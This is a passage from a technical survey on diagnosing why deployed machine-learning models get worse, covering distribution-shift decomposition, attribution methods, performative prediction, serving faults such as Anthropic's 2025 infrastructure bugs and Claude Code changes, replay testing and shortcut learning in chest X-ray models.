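$$E_1 - E_0 = \sum_g (\pi_{1g} - \pi_{0g})\,e_{0g} + \sum_g \pi_{1g}\,(e_{1g} - e_{0g})$$

In the example the mix term is $-0.3 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 12 = 3$ points and the within-group term is zero.

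Real samples give a less certain answer. With 1,000 labels a week, the company has only 200 long messages from the first week and 500 from the second. Even if the measured rates matched the table exactly, the 95% error bar on the within-group term would run from about −2.8 to +2.8 points. The labels would be consistent with a change in mix alone, but also with a model that had become noticeably worse on long messages.

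The result also depends on how the groups are chosen. If customers switched from long messages to very long ones, the error rate for "long" would rise, and the formula would count this as a within-group change, even though the cause was again a change in the mix of messages. We also can't tell from the split why long messages are harder. The model may rely on a feature that works only in short ones, in which case both the drift and the model's use of that feature are part of the cause.

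If the mix and the error rates change together, the split also depends on which change is applied first, as *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out. Suppose the error rate on long messages had also risen from 12% to 16%, bringing the total error rate to 9%. Changing the mix first attributes 3 of the 5 points to the mix and 2 to the error rate on long messages. Changing the error rate first attributes 0.8 points to the error rate and 4.2 to the mix. Neither order is more correct. Averaging them gives 3.6 points for the mix and 1.4 for the error rate.

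### Methods that divide the blame

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) extended this averaging to any number of changes. They break the joint distribution into factors, such as the distribution of patients' ages or the distribution of test results given age. For any set of factors, they ask how much performance would change if only those factors shifted. A factor's share of the total change in performance is its Shapley value, an idea from game theory. This is the average change in performance when that factor is added to those already shifted, taken over every possible order of adding them.

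Nobody has data from a world in which only some factors moved, so Zhang and colleagues simulate it by reweighting old examples. For a change in the inputs alone, the importance weight is

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

In the triage example, each old short message gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each old long one gets 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted error rate of the old sample is then $0.8 \times 0.625 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 2.5 \times 12\% = 7\%$. With many features, a classifier trained to separate old messages from new ones can be used to estimate the ratio.

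The method assumes that the investigator knows which variables cause which, and has observed them all. It also assumes that the factors shift independently and that every kind of new case already occurred in the old data, because reweighting can't add cases that are missing. Which factor gets the blame depends on the causal direction. Zhang and colleagues construct two processes, one in which the input causes the outcome and one in which the outcome causes the input. The same model's error increases by the same amount in both, but the increase is due to a change in the input's distribution in the first and in the outcome's distribution in the second. In general, an investigator can't determine the direction from observational data.

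Their main case study trains a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the American Midwest, then applies it to hospitals in the South. The researchers removed some older patients from the Midwestern data to create a known shift. The method attributed 29.5% of the rise in the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) to age. Adding older patients to the training data then reduced the performance gap by 36.6%. This is decent evidence that the method finds a real contributor, but it doesn't verify the 29.5% figure, because the regions also differ in ways nobody controlled for.

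A coarser split needs less causal knowledge. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides a change in loss into three parts: an increase in hard cases that were already common in training, a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and poor results on cases that were rare or absent in training. Those unfamiliar cases have their own term, so the method does not have to use importance weights to cover them.

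A small drop in average accuracy, say from 85% at one hospital to 83% at another, can hide a much larger drop for some group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a procedure called SHIFT to look for such groups. The user sets the minimum group size and the largest acceptable decline. SHIFT uses part of the data to find a suspect group and the rest to test it, separately for covariate shift and for a change in outcomes given the inputs. If either test finds a problem, further tests check whether a shift in a few variables would explain it.

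SHIFT needs labels from both settings but no causal graph. Its follow-up tests flag a variable when they fail to reject it as an explanation. With a small sample they reject very little, so a flag is then only a lead to check.

Singh and colleagues tested the procedure on a model that predicts public health insurance coverage. The model was trained in Nebraska and applied in Louisiana, where its average accuracy fell by 13.7%. Accuracy fell by 19.4% in one group, which made up about half of the Louisiana data, and SHIFT flagged demographic variables. Updating the model only for that group and those variables gave an AUC (a measure of how well a model ranks cases, where 50 is chance) of 74.8, compared with 73.0 for full retraining. The error bars overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update may be slight.

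In their other case, a hospital readmission model, SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both covariate shift and outcome shift. The two hospitals had extracted this number differently. Once the researchers corrected the extraction, the covariate test no longer found a significant problem. The apparent drift was partly a data pipeline fault, like the failed join that Leest and colleagues describe.

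Banks need a procedure that an auditor can follow, and Yiqing Wang (2026) proposes one with four steps in *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*. The procedure again tracks the KS statistic, here the largest gap between the score distributions of borrowers who repaid and those who did not. A larger gap means the model separates the two groups better.

1. Resample the data many times to get an error bar for the percentage decline. Continue only if the whole bar lies beyond the bank's limit, which is −20% in the simulations.
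2. Set aside products that exist in only one period, and reweight the rest to the current product mix. Stop if this brings the decline back within the limit.
3. Reweight the old borrowers again to match the current ones on all the model's inputs. Stop if this explains the remainder.
4. Treat whatever is left as deterioration of the model.

The evidence comes only from simulations. In one, the share of a high-risk group rose from 35% to 75% and the KS statistic fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old data gave a KS statistic of 20.7%, so covariate shift accounted for essentially all of the fall. In another, the inputs had the same distribution in both periods, but the scores separated good and bad borrowers less well in the second, and the statistic fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting the old data gave 75.4%, so the procedure correctly moved on to step 4.

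In that second simulation, the domain classifier should have scored 0.5, the value for pure guessing, because there was no difference to find. It scored 0.644, which Wang regards as close to uninformative. Scoring a classifier on its own training data could produce such a figure, and testing on a held-out half, as Rabanser and colleagues did, would guard against this. The label on step 4 is also too strong, because a frozen model has not itself deteriorated, and the remainder could come from concept drift, bad labels or a serving fault.

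### Drift that does no harm

Data change all the time, usually without much effect, so a drift alarm in the same week as a rise in errors may be a coincidence. Rabanser and colleagues split a set of object photographs by camera angle and detected a clear shift that did not hurt the classifier at all. They also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the two sets slant differently.

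Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared 15 existing detectors on 14 shifts. On one shift, in income data, the model's accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 detectors raised an alarm almost every time. The team's own detector raised no alarm there, but it raised false alarms on several other shifts that they class as benign. They call a shift benign if it lowers accuracy by no more than about 4.8 points, so the triage model's three-point rise in errors would count as benign.

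They also show why detectors of this kind can't match harm perfectly. Let $M$ be the set of inputs that the model gets wrong. If the correct answers stay the same, then

$$E_1 - E_0 = P_1(M) - P_0(M)$$

Only movement into or out of $M$ affects the error rate. A huge change elsewhere sets off an alarm but leaves the error rate the same. Even a small change can raise it substantially. If a new product generates about 3% of all messages and the model gets all of those wrong, total error rises from 4% to about 7%. Such a change is easy to miss. When Rabanser and colleagues altered only 10% of the images, their best test detected the shift 25% of the time with 100 images and 66% of the time with 10,000.

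The triage company can check a suspected drift by reweighting its old labelled messages to match the new ones. If customers have switched from email to the mobile app and the model does equally well on both, the reweighted error rate stays at 4%, and the switch doesn't explain the rise. If reweighting by length gives 7%, the change in length is enough to explain it. Other causes could still be present if they offset each other, and the result holds only if long messages mean the same thing as before.

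### Predictions that change the outcomes

Unlike in the cases so far, the correct answers often depend on the model itself. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied predictions that influence the outcome they aim to predict, and noted that people who overlook this influence see it as drift and respond by retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts two medical cases. If a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, staff may prevent the return, making the prediction wrong. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may withhold treatment as futile, and the prediction can cause the death.

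A self-defeating prediction makes a good model look bad. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 of 1,000 patients. Without extra treatment, 60 of those 100 would deteriorate, as would 40 of the other 900. Doctors act on the alerts and prevent half of the 60 cases. The records then show that 30% of alerts were right, down from 60%, and that the model caught 30 of 70 cases (43%), also down from 60%. Yet the model predicts as well as before which patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. Retraining on these records would teach it that such patients are at lower risk, and it might stop raising the alerts that protect them.

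Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a correction. If $D$ is the bad outcome, $A$ an alert and $CE$ the model's causal effect on the overall rate of bad outcomes, the share of alerts that would have been right without intervention is

$$P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE}{P(A)}$$

In the example, the model lowers the overall rate from 10% to 7%, so $CE = -0.03$, and the corrected figure is $0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60$. To estimate $CE$, Ansari and colleagues combine the effect of the treatment with the change in how many patients receive it. In their simulations, a 16-point rise in the probability of treatment biased the observed share of correct alerts by about 65%, and the correction removed the bias. The correction requires an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which depends on there being no unmeasured differences between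 treated and untreated patients, an assumption nobody can fully test. It also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts. Withholding the output for randomly chosen patients would avoid most of this modelling, but it denies them help that may have become standard care.

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose randomizing before anyone deploys a model. They assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes of the two groups. If the bad outcome has probability $\alpha_0$ under one prediction and $\alpha_1$ under the other, the number of cases needed per group is

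$$N = \frac{2\,\bar{\alpha}\,(1-\bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_0-\alpha_1)^2}\;\chi^2_{\delta}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the two probabilities and $\chi^2_{\delta}$ is 3.84 for the usual 5% standard. An effect as large as 60% against 30% needs only about 22 cases per group, while 7% against 4% needs about 444. Even these numbers are optimistic, since at that size the expected difference only just reaches significance and a real test would miss it about half the time. The simple version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone equally.

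The triage company's complaint-based labels also have a feedback problem, because a correct urgent flag prevents the complaint that would have shown it was needed. This doesn't affect the 4% and 7% figures as long as the staff who label the sample judge urgency from the message and not from how the case turned out.

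## Faults in the software around the model

A serving fault is an error in the software that feeds, configures or runs the model. Noise, drift and reliance on an unintended feature can raise the error rate even when that software works as intended. Engineers should rule out a serving fault first, because it can look like any of the other three and they can often find it by comparing logs, without waiting for labels.

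Suppose an update to the triage software starts cutting messages off after the first few lines. Customers still send 80% short messages and 20% long ones, and the model still gets 2% of the short ones wrong. But the model now receives only the beginning of the long ones, and its error rate on them rises from 12% to 27%. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 27% = 7%.

If the company measures length from the text the model received, every message in the new logs counts as short. The formula that splits a rise in the error rate into a mix term and a within-group term then gives −2 points for the mix, because a switch to short messages should have lowered the error rate to 2%. It gives +5 points for a higher error rate on short messages. An investigator could wrongly conclude that customers now write shorter messages and that the correct answers for short messages have changed.

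Papasian and Underwood (2020), in *How ML Breaks*, reviewed outages in one large machine-learning pipeline. According to slides from a 2021 talk, posted on the website of the computing association USENIX, 40% of the failures were inherent to distributed systems (software spread over many computers) and 30% to machine learning. Outages are easier to notice than a quiet rise in errors, so the shares may differ for the kind of problem discussed here.

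Many teams also don't record what they would need to recognize a fault. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, mostly in banking and e-commerce. Teams in five of the seven sessions tracked statistics of the features their models received, such as the share of missing values. Teams in only two sessions systematically recorded which data operations feed which others, and teams in only one recorded how fresh the feature tables were. Most of these teams would notice that a feature had shifted but would have to ask around to find out why.

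### A change in customers or a change in the records

In their work on counterfactual testing, Leest and colleagues separate the process that generates the population's true features and outcomes, $P(X,Y)$, from the software's conversion of true values into recorded ones, $P(X^* \mid X)$. Drift changes the first process and a recording fault changes the second, but the model and most monitoring tools receive only the recorded values, $X^*$.

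In the example of the streaming service with the failed join, the records alone can't distinguish a software fault from a real change in behaviour. The service had 1,000 subscribers, 100 of them inactive. Inactive subscribers left at a rate of 60% and active ones at 4%. The records now show 550 people with no activity. Either the join has failed for half of the 900 active subscribers, or those 450 people have stopped listening and now leave as often as other inactive subscribers do.

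| | Failed join | Real fall in listening |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers recorded as inactive | 550 | 550 |
| How many of them will leave | 78 (14%) | 330 (60%) |
| Expected from importance weighting | 330 | 330 |
| Expected from optimal transport | 78 | 78 |

Importance weighting counts each old inactive subscriber 5.5 times to match the new records, and 60% of those old subscribers left. Optimal transport, in an idealized form, pairs each new record with an old subscriber and keeps the old outcome, so it treats the 450 as active people for whom only the recorded numbers have changed. The records are the same in both columns, so each method gives the same answer in both and is right in only one.

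The first column also looks like concept drift. Among subscribers recorded as inactive, the share who leave has fallen from 60% to 14%, so $P(Y \mid X^*)$ has changed. But $P(Y \mid X)$ has not, since 60% of subscribers who really don't listen still leave. A detector using recorded features and labels would correctly report that the relation between them had changed.

The tests by Leest and colleagues on real subscriber data, mentioned earlier, also showed that each method was accurate only when its assumption about the cause was right. They simulated a behaviour change by adding more low-activity users, and a failed join by setting activity to zero in a random half of the rows. When both happened together, importance weighting's estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.11 and optimal transport's by 0.36. Assuming that nothing had changed gave an error of only 0.06, perhaps because the two changes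 partly cancelled out.

Choosing between explanations that fit the data equally well requires information about the software itself, such as a flag on each row for whether the join succeeded, the age of the table that supplied a value, or the version of the code that computed it. Leest and colleagues use such information to reproduce the fault on old, labelled records. If a join now fails for 30% of rows, they blank the same columns in 30% of the old rows and fill the gaps as the live system would. They then reweight the old rows to match the current population, using only data the fault did not affect, and score the model on them. On the subscriber data with missing values, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for importance weighting and 0.157 for optimal transport. On loan defaults with missing values, however, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate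 of F1.

The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help, which often can't be judged from the size of the fault. In a simulated twelve-week run with five faults, a join that failed for a substantial share of subscribers in week 6 barely affected the model, while a changed table of payment types did more damage. In week 12, restoring an out-of-date activity table would have lowered F1. However, the researchers injected all the faults, and in the main experiments they assumed that engineers had already identified each one. The results therefore show how to measure the damage from a known fault, but not how to find an unknown one. The method also missed a sharp real decline in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled.

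### Features computed differently in training and in service

Some recording faults are there from the first day because one program prepares the training data and another prepares the inputs in service. Engineers call the result training-serving skew. Zinkevich's *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practice at Google, uses the term for any gap between performance in training and in service, including gaps caused by drift or feedback. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) uses it for a difference between the feature values used in training and those the model receives in production, which is closer to a serving fault as defined here.

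The triage model's count of messages per customer per day could easily go wrong in this way. Suppose a customer sends five messages on Monday about a lost parcel. A nightly job builds the training table and writes a count of 5 next to all five messages, but in service the first message arrives with a count of 1. A model trained on that table learns that high counts go with urgency, so in service it will tend to underrate the first report of a serious problem. The usual remedy is a point-in-time join, which gives each training example the value the feature had when the message arrived.

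Timestamps are not always enough to work out what value of a feature the live model used. *USDB* (2026), which describes a storage system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reports that new recommendation models often do better in offline tests but worse in live ones. A main reason is that the two use different histories of user behaviour. If someone watches a video at 10:00 and the signal reaches the server at 10:30, a recommendation made at 10:05 could not have used it, but a training example built later from timestamps would include it. ByteDance therefore tracks which records the live model could see and filters out those that arrived late.

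A feature can also be out of date when both programs are correct. Zinkevich describes a table at the Google Play app store that nobody had refreshed for six months. Refreshing it raised the rate of app installs by 2%. Nothing had crashed, and such losses tend to build up gradually, so a serving fault can begin without a jump in the error rate.

A mismatch that has existed since launch is part of the triage model's usual 4%. It can explain the rise to 7% only if something increased its effect, such as a longer delay in updating the counts or a new model version that depends more on them.

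### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

Faults in the software that runs an LLM can be harder to find, because there may be no table of features to inspect. In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August and found three separate bugs.

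The first began on August 5, when a routing error started sending some ordinary requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until August 29, when a routine change in how the company distributed requests among its servers sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Routing was also "sticky", so if a user's request went to the wrong server, the follow-up requests probably went there too. Some people therefore had a long run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

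The second bug began on August 25 with a misconfiguration on the servers that use TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

A workaround added in December 2024 had been hiding the third bug. Engineers had added it because the TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. They later traced that problem to numerical precision. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to 32 bits for speed, so two parts of the software could rank different tokens highest. On August 26, 2025, they deployed a rewrite that fixed this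 mismatch, and they removed the workaround because it seemed unnecessary. This exposed the third bug, in which a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

This bug looked very much like noise. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The behaviour also changed depending on which operations ran before or after, and on whether debugging tools were turned on. The engineers isolated the bug with a short program that reproduced the error on TPUs but gave correct results on ordinary processors. They switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

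Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline, which the company attributes partly to Claude often recovering from isolated mistakes and partly to its own overreliance on noisy tests. The routing error would also have been hard to detect in an average. Suppose a model fails 10% of test tasks normally and 30% when the wrong server handles them. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 10.16%, and a tester would need about 555,000 tasks before the change and as many after it to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 16% misrouted, the failure rate is 13.2%, and the tester would need about 1,600 tasks in each period. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would take only about 63 tasks on each. A test that never passed through the router would not detect the error, however many tasks it included. For this reason, Anthropic now plans to run quality evaluations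 continuously on its production systems.

The three bugs caused different symptoms and affected different models and hardware platforms at different rates, so together the complaints looked like a random, general decline. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them with a routine load-balancing change made that day. Strict privacy controls also kept the engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong.

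Bugs with more specific symptoms may have been fixed sooner. After eight days, Anthropic rolled back the change that caused the stray characters, but the routing error, which only made answers worse, went on for 30 days before the first fix. Anthropic first confirmed the compiler bug on Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, and rolled back the change there on September 4. Users' complaints about Opus 3 then matched the same pattern. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too, as a sensible precaution. It therefore remains unclear whether the bug ever affected Sonnet 4.

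### The Claude Code changes

The complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 also had three overlapping causes. This time the company could immediately confirm that its API, through which developers use the models directly, was unaffected, so the weights were an unlikely cause and the company could focus its search on the product built around them.

| Change | Active | Sessions affected | What isolated it |
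|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | March 4 to April 7 | Those left on the default setting | Users' complaints after a change the company had announced |
| Deleted reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | Those idle for over an hour at some point | Users' specific, reproducible examples |
| Length instruction | April 16 to April 20 | Those using the new standing instructions | Tests that removed lines of the prompt |

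The first two changes overlapped for almost two weeks. From April 10 to April 16, none of the three was active for users who had installed the latest version. A user's experience therefore depended on the date, their settings and whether they had taken a long break.

Because of the deletion bug, every request after the idle hour included an instruction for the API to keep only the most recent block of the model's reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, the API deleted even the reasoning behind the current step. As the session continued, the model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The deletions also stopped the service from reusing stored work from earlier requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner. The same bug therefore probably caused both the complaints about forgetfulness and the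 seemingly unrelated complaints about limits.

The bug had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One of them changed how reasoning was displayed, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. The company took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Afterwards it had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not find it.

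The length instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation) and ran a broader set of evaluations. The 3% drop appeared on one of these evaluations for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A small drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, like a false alarm on one of many control charts, but chance is somewhat less likely when the drop appears in two models, and removing a line from a prompt takes little effort.

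A user with enough logs could see part of this from outside. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Lower effort and deleted reasoning would both produce this pattern, so the logs could confirm that Claude's behaviour had changed but not show how much each cause contributed.

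### A search that found no large fault

Investigations of such complaints don't always find a major bug. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team behind Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, investigated similar complaints in October 2025. The team changed its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that produced it. It ran evaluations on each type of hardware and each version of the client program since 0.40, and tested recent prompt changes separately. It also trained models to predict whether users would keep using Codex, based on details such as hardware, version, operating system and time of day.

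Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the team removed it. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose had caused answers to switch language mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The symptom resembles Anthropic's stray Thai words, but the fault was in a different part of the software. The team also compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions and found two extra line breaks, which were harmless.

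None of this explained a steady decline. Part of the cause seemed to be a change in use. More sessions had grown so long that the software had to replace the conversation with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that performance fell with each summary. The summarizing code could also be improved, so the software was partly at fault. A search like this may still miss something, but testing each version and type of hardware separately makes it much less likely that a large fault in any of them went unnoticed.

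### Releases, servers and sessions

If errors start to rise on the day of a software release, that is a reason to suspect the release. The timing is weak evidence if the company releases software every few days, since almost any rise will then closely follow a release. The date can also mislead. A routing error from August 5 became noticeable only after an unrelated change on August 29. Releases also often include several changes. Anthropic shipped the length instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse answers that week could reasonably have blamed the new model. A provider's customers may have little evidence besides dates. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice of October 27, listed three affected API components and initially gave no cause.

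Errors concentrated in one part of the system are more informative, particularly if requests are assigned to that part at random. If a router assigns messages to ten identical servers at random, all ten receive about the same mix of customers. Drift would raise the error rate on all of them, so a rise on only one suggests a fault in that server. With sticky routing, which keeps sending each user to the same server, the comparison should count users rather than requests, because one user whose requests often fail may send hundreds of them to the same server.

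Comparing error rates across software versions or session types gives weaker evidence, because users' own behavior determines which group they fall into. People who install updates promptly may also give the model harder tasks, and sessions that sit idle for an hour may involve longer projects. A higher error rate in those groups could then come from the work rather than the software. Running the same test tasks on each version, as the Codex team did, avoids the problem.

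### Replaying inputs through a clean copy

The most direct test is to replay past inputs through a clean copy, with the same weights but software and settings known to work. According to Zinkevich, a model should return exactly the same result for the same example in training and in deployment, and a discrepancy probably indicates an engineering error.

Replaying only the logged inputs misses faults that alter the text before it reaches the model. Suppose the triage company has 1,000 labelled messages from the bad week, 70 of which the model got wrong. Its engineers first give the clean copy the logged inputs $x^*$, which are the shortened texts. The clean copy makes the same 70 errors because the texts had already been shortened. The engineers then process the original messages $x$ with the old software and compare the results with the logged inputs, and 200 of the 1,000 differ. Given the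 full texts, the clean copy makes 40 errors, so the fault accounts for the additional 30. If the first replay had changed the outputs, the fault would lie in the settings or in the software that runs the model, as with the faulty search for probable tokens.

Comparing the inputs requires no labels, which are needed only to count the errors that a difference causes. For a classifier without random elements, a single mismatch shows that the two paths differ, provided the replay itself didn't cause it. For example, if the clean copy looks up how many messages a customer has sent, it has to use the count at the time, not today's. Zinkevich therefore recommends logging the features as the model received them, at least for a small fraction of examples.

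LLMs make replay harder. Their outputs vary even without a fault, so engineers have to compare error rates over many replays. The replay also has to recreate the conditions that triggered the fault. A request sent alone to a server with little traffic may never be processed at the batch size at which the compiler bug appeared. Replaying Claude Code's logged requests exactly would have repeated the deletion bug, since each request carried the instruction to discard reasoning. An engineer would have had to rebuild the session without that instruction to make the symptom disappear.

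If the triage model still makes 70 errors when it receives the original messages through the old software, the update did not cause them. The old software may still differ from the program that prepared the training data, which the company can check by running the same messages through both. If their outputs match, the cause must be in the messages, their correct answers or the model's weights, which are the same in the clean copy and the model in service.

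## What it means to rely on an unintended feature

If the software passes these checks, the next possible cause to examine is what the model learned. Training makes a model more sensitive to some features of its input than to others. A feature's learned salience is how strongly it influences the output as a result of training. Reliance is learned salience measured by intervention, which means changing one feature while holding the rest of the input fixed.

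Take the automatic footer, such as "Sent from my phone", that some phones add to messages. Let $x^*_{+}$ be a message with the footer and $x^*_{-}$ the same message without it. The triage model's average reliance on the footer is

$$R = \operatorname{E}\big[f(w,c,x^*_{+},r) - f(w,c,x^*_{-},r)\big]$$

The average is over the incoming messages and, for an LLM, over the random draws $r$. The output $f$ can be an urgency score between 0 and 1, or the verdict, with 1 for urgent and 0 for routine. If the footer raises the average score from 0.30 to 0.50, $R$ is 0.20. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) defines the same quantity for image classifiers. $R$ is the average treatment effect used in medical trials, with a feature in place of the drug and the model in place of the patient.

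Effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average. If the footer adds 0.2 to the scores of half the messages and subtracts 0.2 from the scores of the other half, $R$ is zero, although the footer affects every message. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for text models, also defines the effect on a single input and an absolute version that ignores the sign. With an LLM, the investigator should average repeated runs on each input before taking the absolute value, or sampling noise will look like reliance.

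A footer is easy to delete, but other features are harder to change without changing anything else. Goyal and colleagues note that to find out whether a classifier relies on a person's sex to recognize doctors, one would ideally replace each man in the pictures with a woman in the same clothes and position.

### Correlation and attention weights

A feature can predict a model's output well without influencing it. Goyal and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. When they switched the colour of a bar, the network gave the same answer, so it did not rely on colour. TCAV, an explanation method that depends on correlations, still gave colour the maximum score of 1.0.

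The same gap appears in text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected ten surface patterns that went with a particular answer in the training data. An LLM then rewrote sentences to remove a pattern while keeping the logical relation. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Both models had the same training data, so studying the data alone could not have revealed this difference. Neither model relied on the pattern in which the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second "never" or "no", although the odds of a contradiction were ten times higher for such pairs. The counts for both models are probably a little too high, because the rewriting often removed several patterns at once.

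Attention weights are also a poor guide to reliance. A transformer, the type of network behind most LLMs, repeatedly updates its representation of each token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. Each token contributes its weight $a$ multiplied by the content $v$ that it passes on. In a simplified case where $v$ is a push towards "urgent", a footer with 90% of the attention and a $v$ of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the "urgent" score, while the word "tomorrow", with 10% of the attention and a $v$ of 5, adds 0.5. A real model has many such steps, and later ones can amplify or cancel the results of earlier ones.

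### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data similar to the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once location no longer matched the category. Rules based on shape or on the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would also have fitted the training images, so the data gave the network no indication that shape was the intended rule.

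*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the problem in a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in Indiana. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

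Much of the higher figure could have come from recognizing the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the others. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one therefore gives an AUC of 0.861 without using any information about the lungs. Recognizing the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from one hospital system. In those tests, the network's AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

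To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia. When both systems had the same share of pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the two systems and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the shares were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from the two systems and 0.641 on Indiana's. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the fall from 0.732 to 0.641 is uncertain, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too large for the small sample to explain.

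The study also includes heatmaps that highlight the metal tokens technicians place on patients to mark left and right. The heatmaps come from a different network, which the team had trained to predict the hospital. They show that the tokens identify a hospital, but they can't show that the pneumonia network used them.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, checked directly whether models used such markers. They copied the method of several published COVID-19 detectors, whose positive and negative training images came from separate collections, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The models lost half their performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Simpler models had the same drop. The drop also persisted when the team counted a Spanish image as positive only if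 a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so a different meaning of "positive" probably wasn't the cause.

DeGrave and colleagues then made saliency maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the output. The maps often highlighted the left–right markers, but a highlighted region shows only where the influence comes from. Bright colour over the lungs could mean that the model detects disease or that it responds to the image's exposure. So the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. In the published pair, the log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one. The rise multiplies the odds by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. None lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score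 more.

### Who decides that a feature is unintended

Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the model's purpose. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended rule is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". Failure on new data is a useful warning sign, but some unintended features work everywhere, so tests on new data can't determine on their own whether a feature is unintended. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that recognizes the chest tube doctors insert to treat it. Such a model could pass tests in many hospitals and still miss patients arriving at an emergency department, who have no tube yet. If the task were to count past cases in an archive, the tube would be good evidence.

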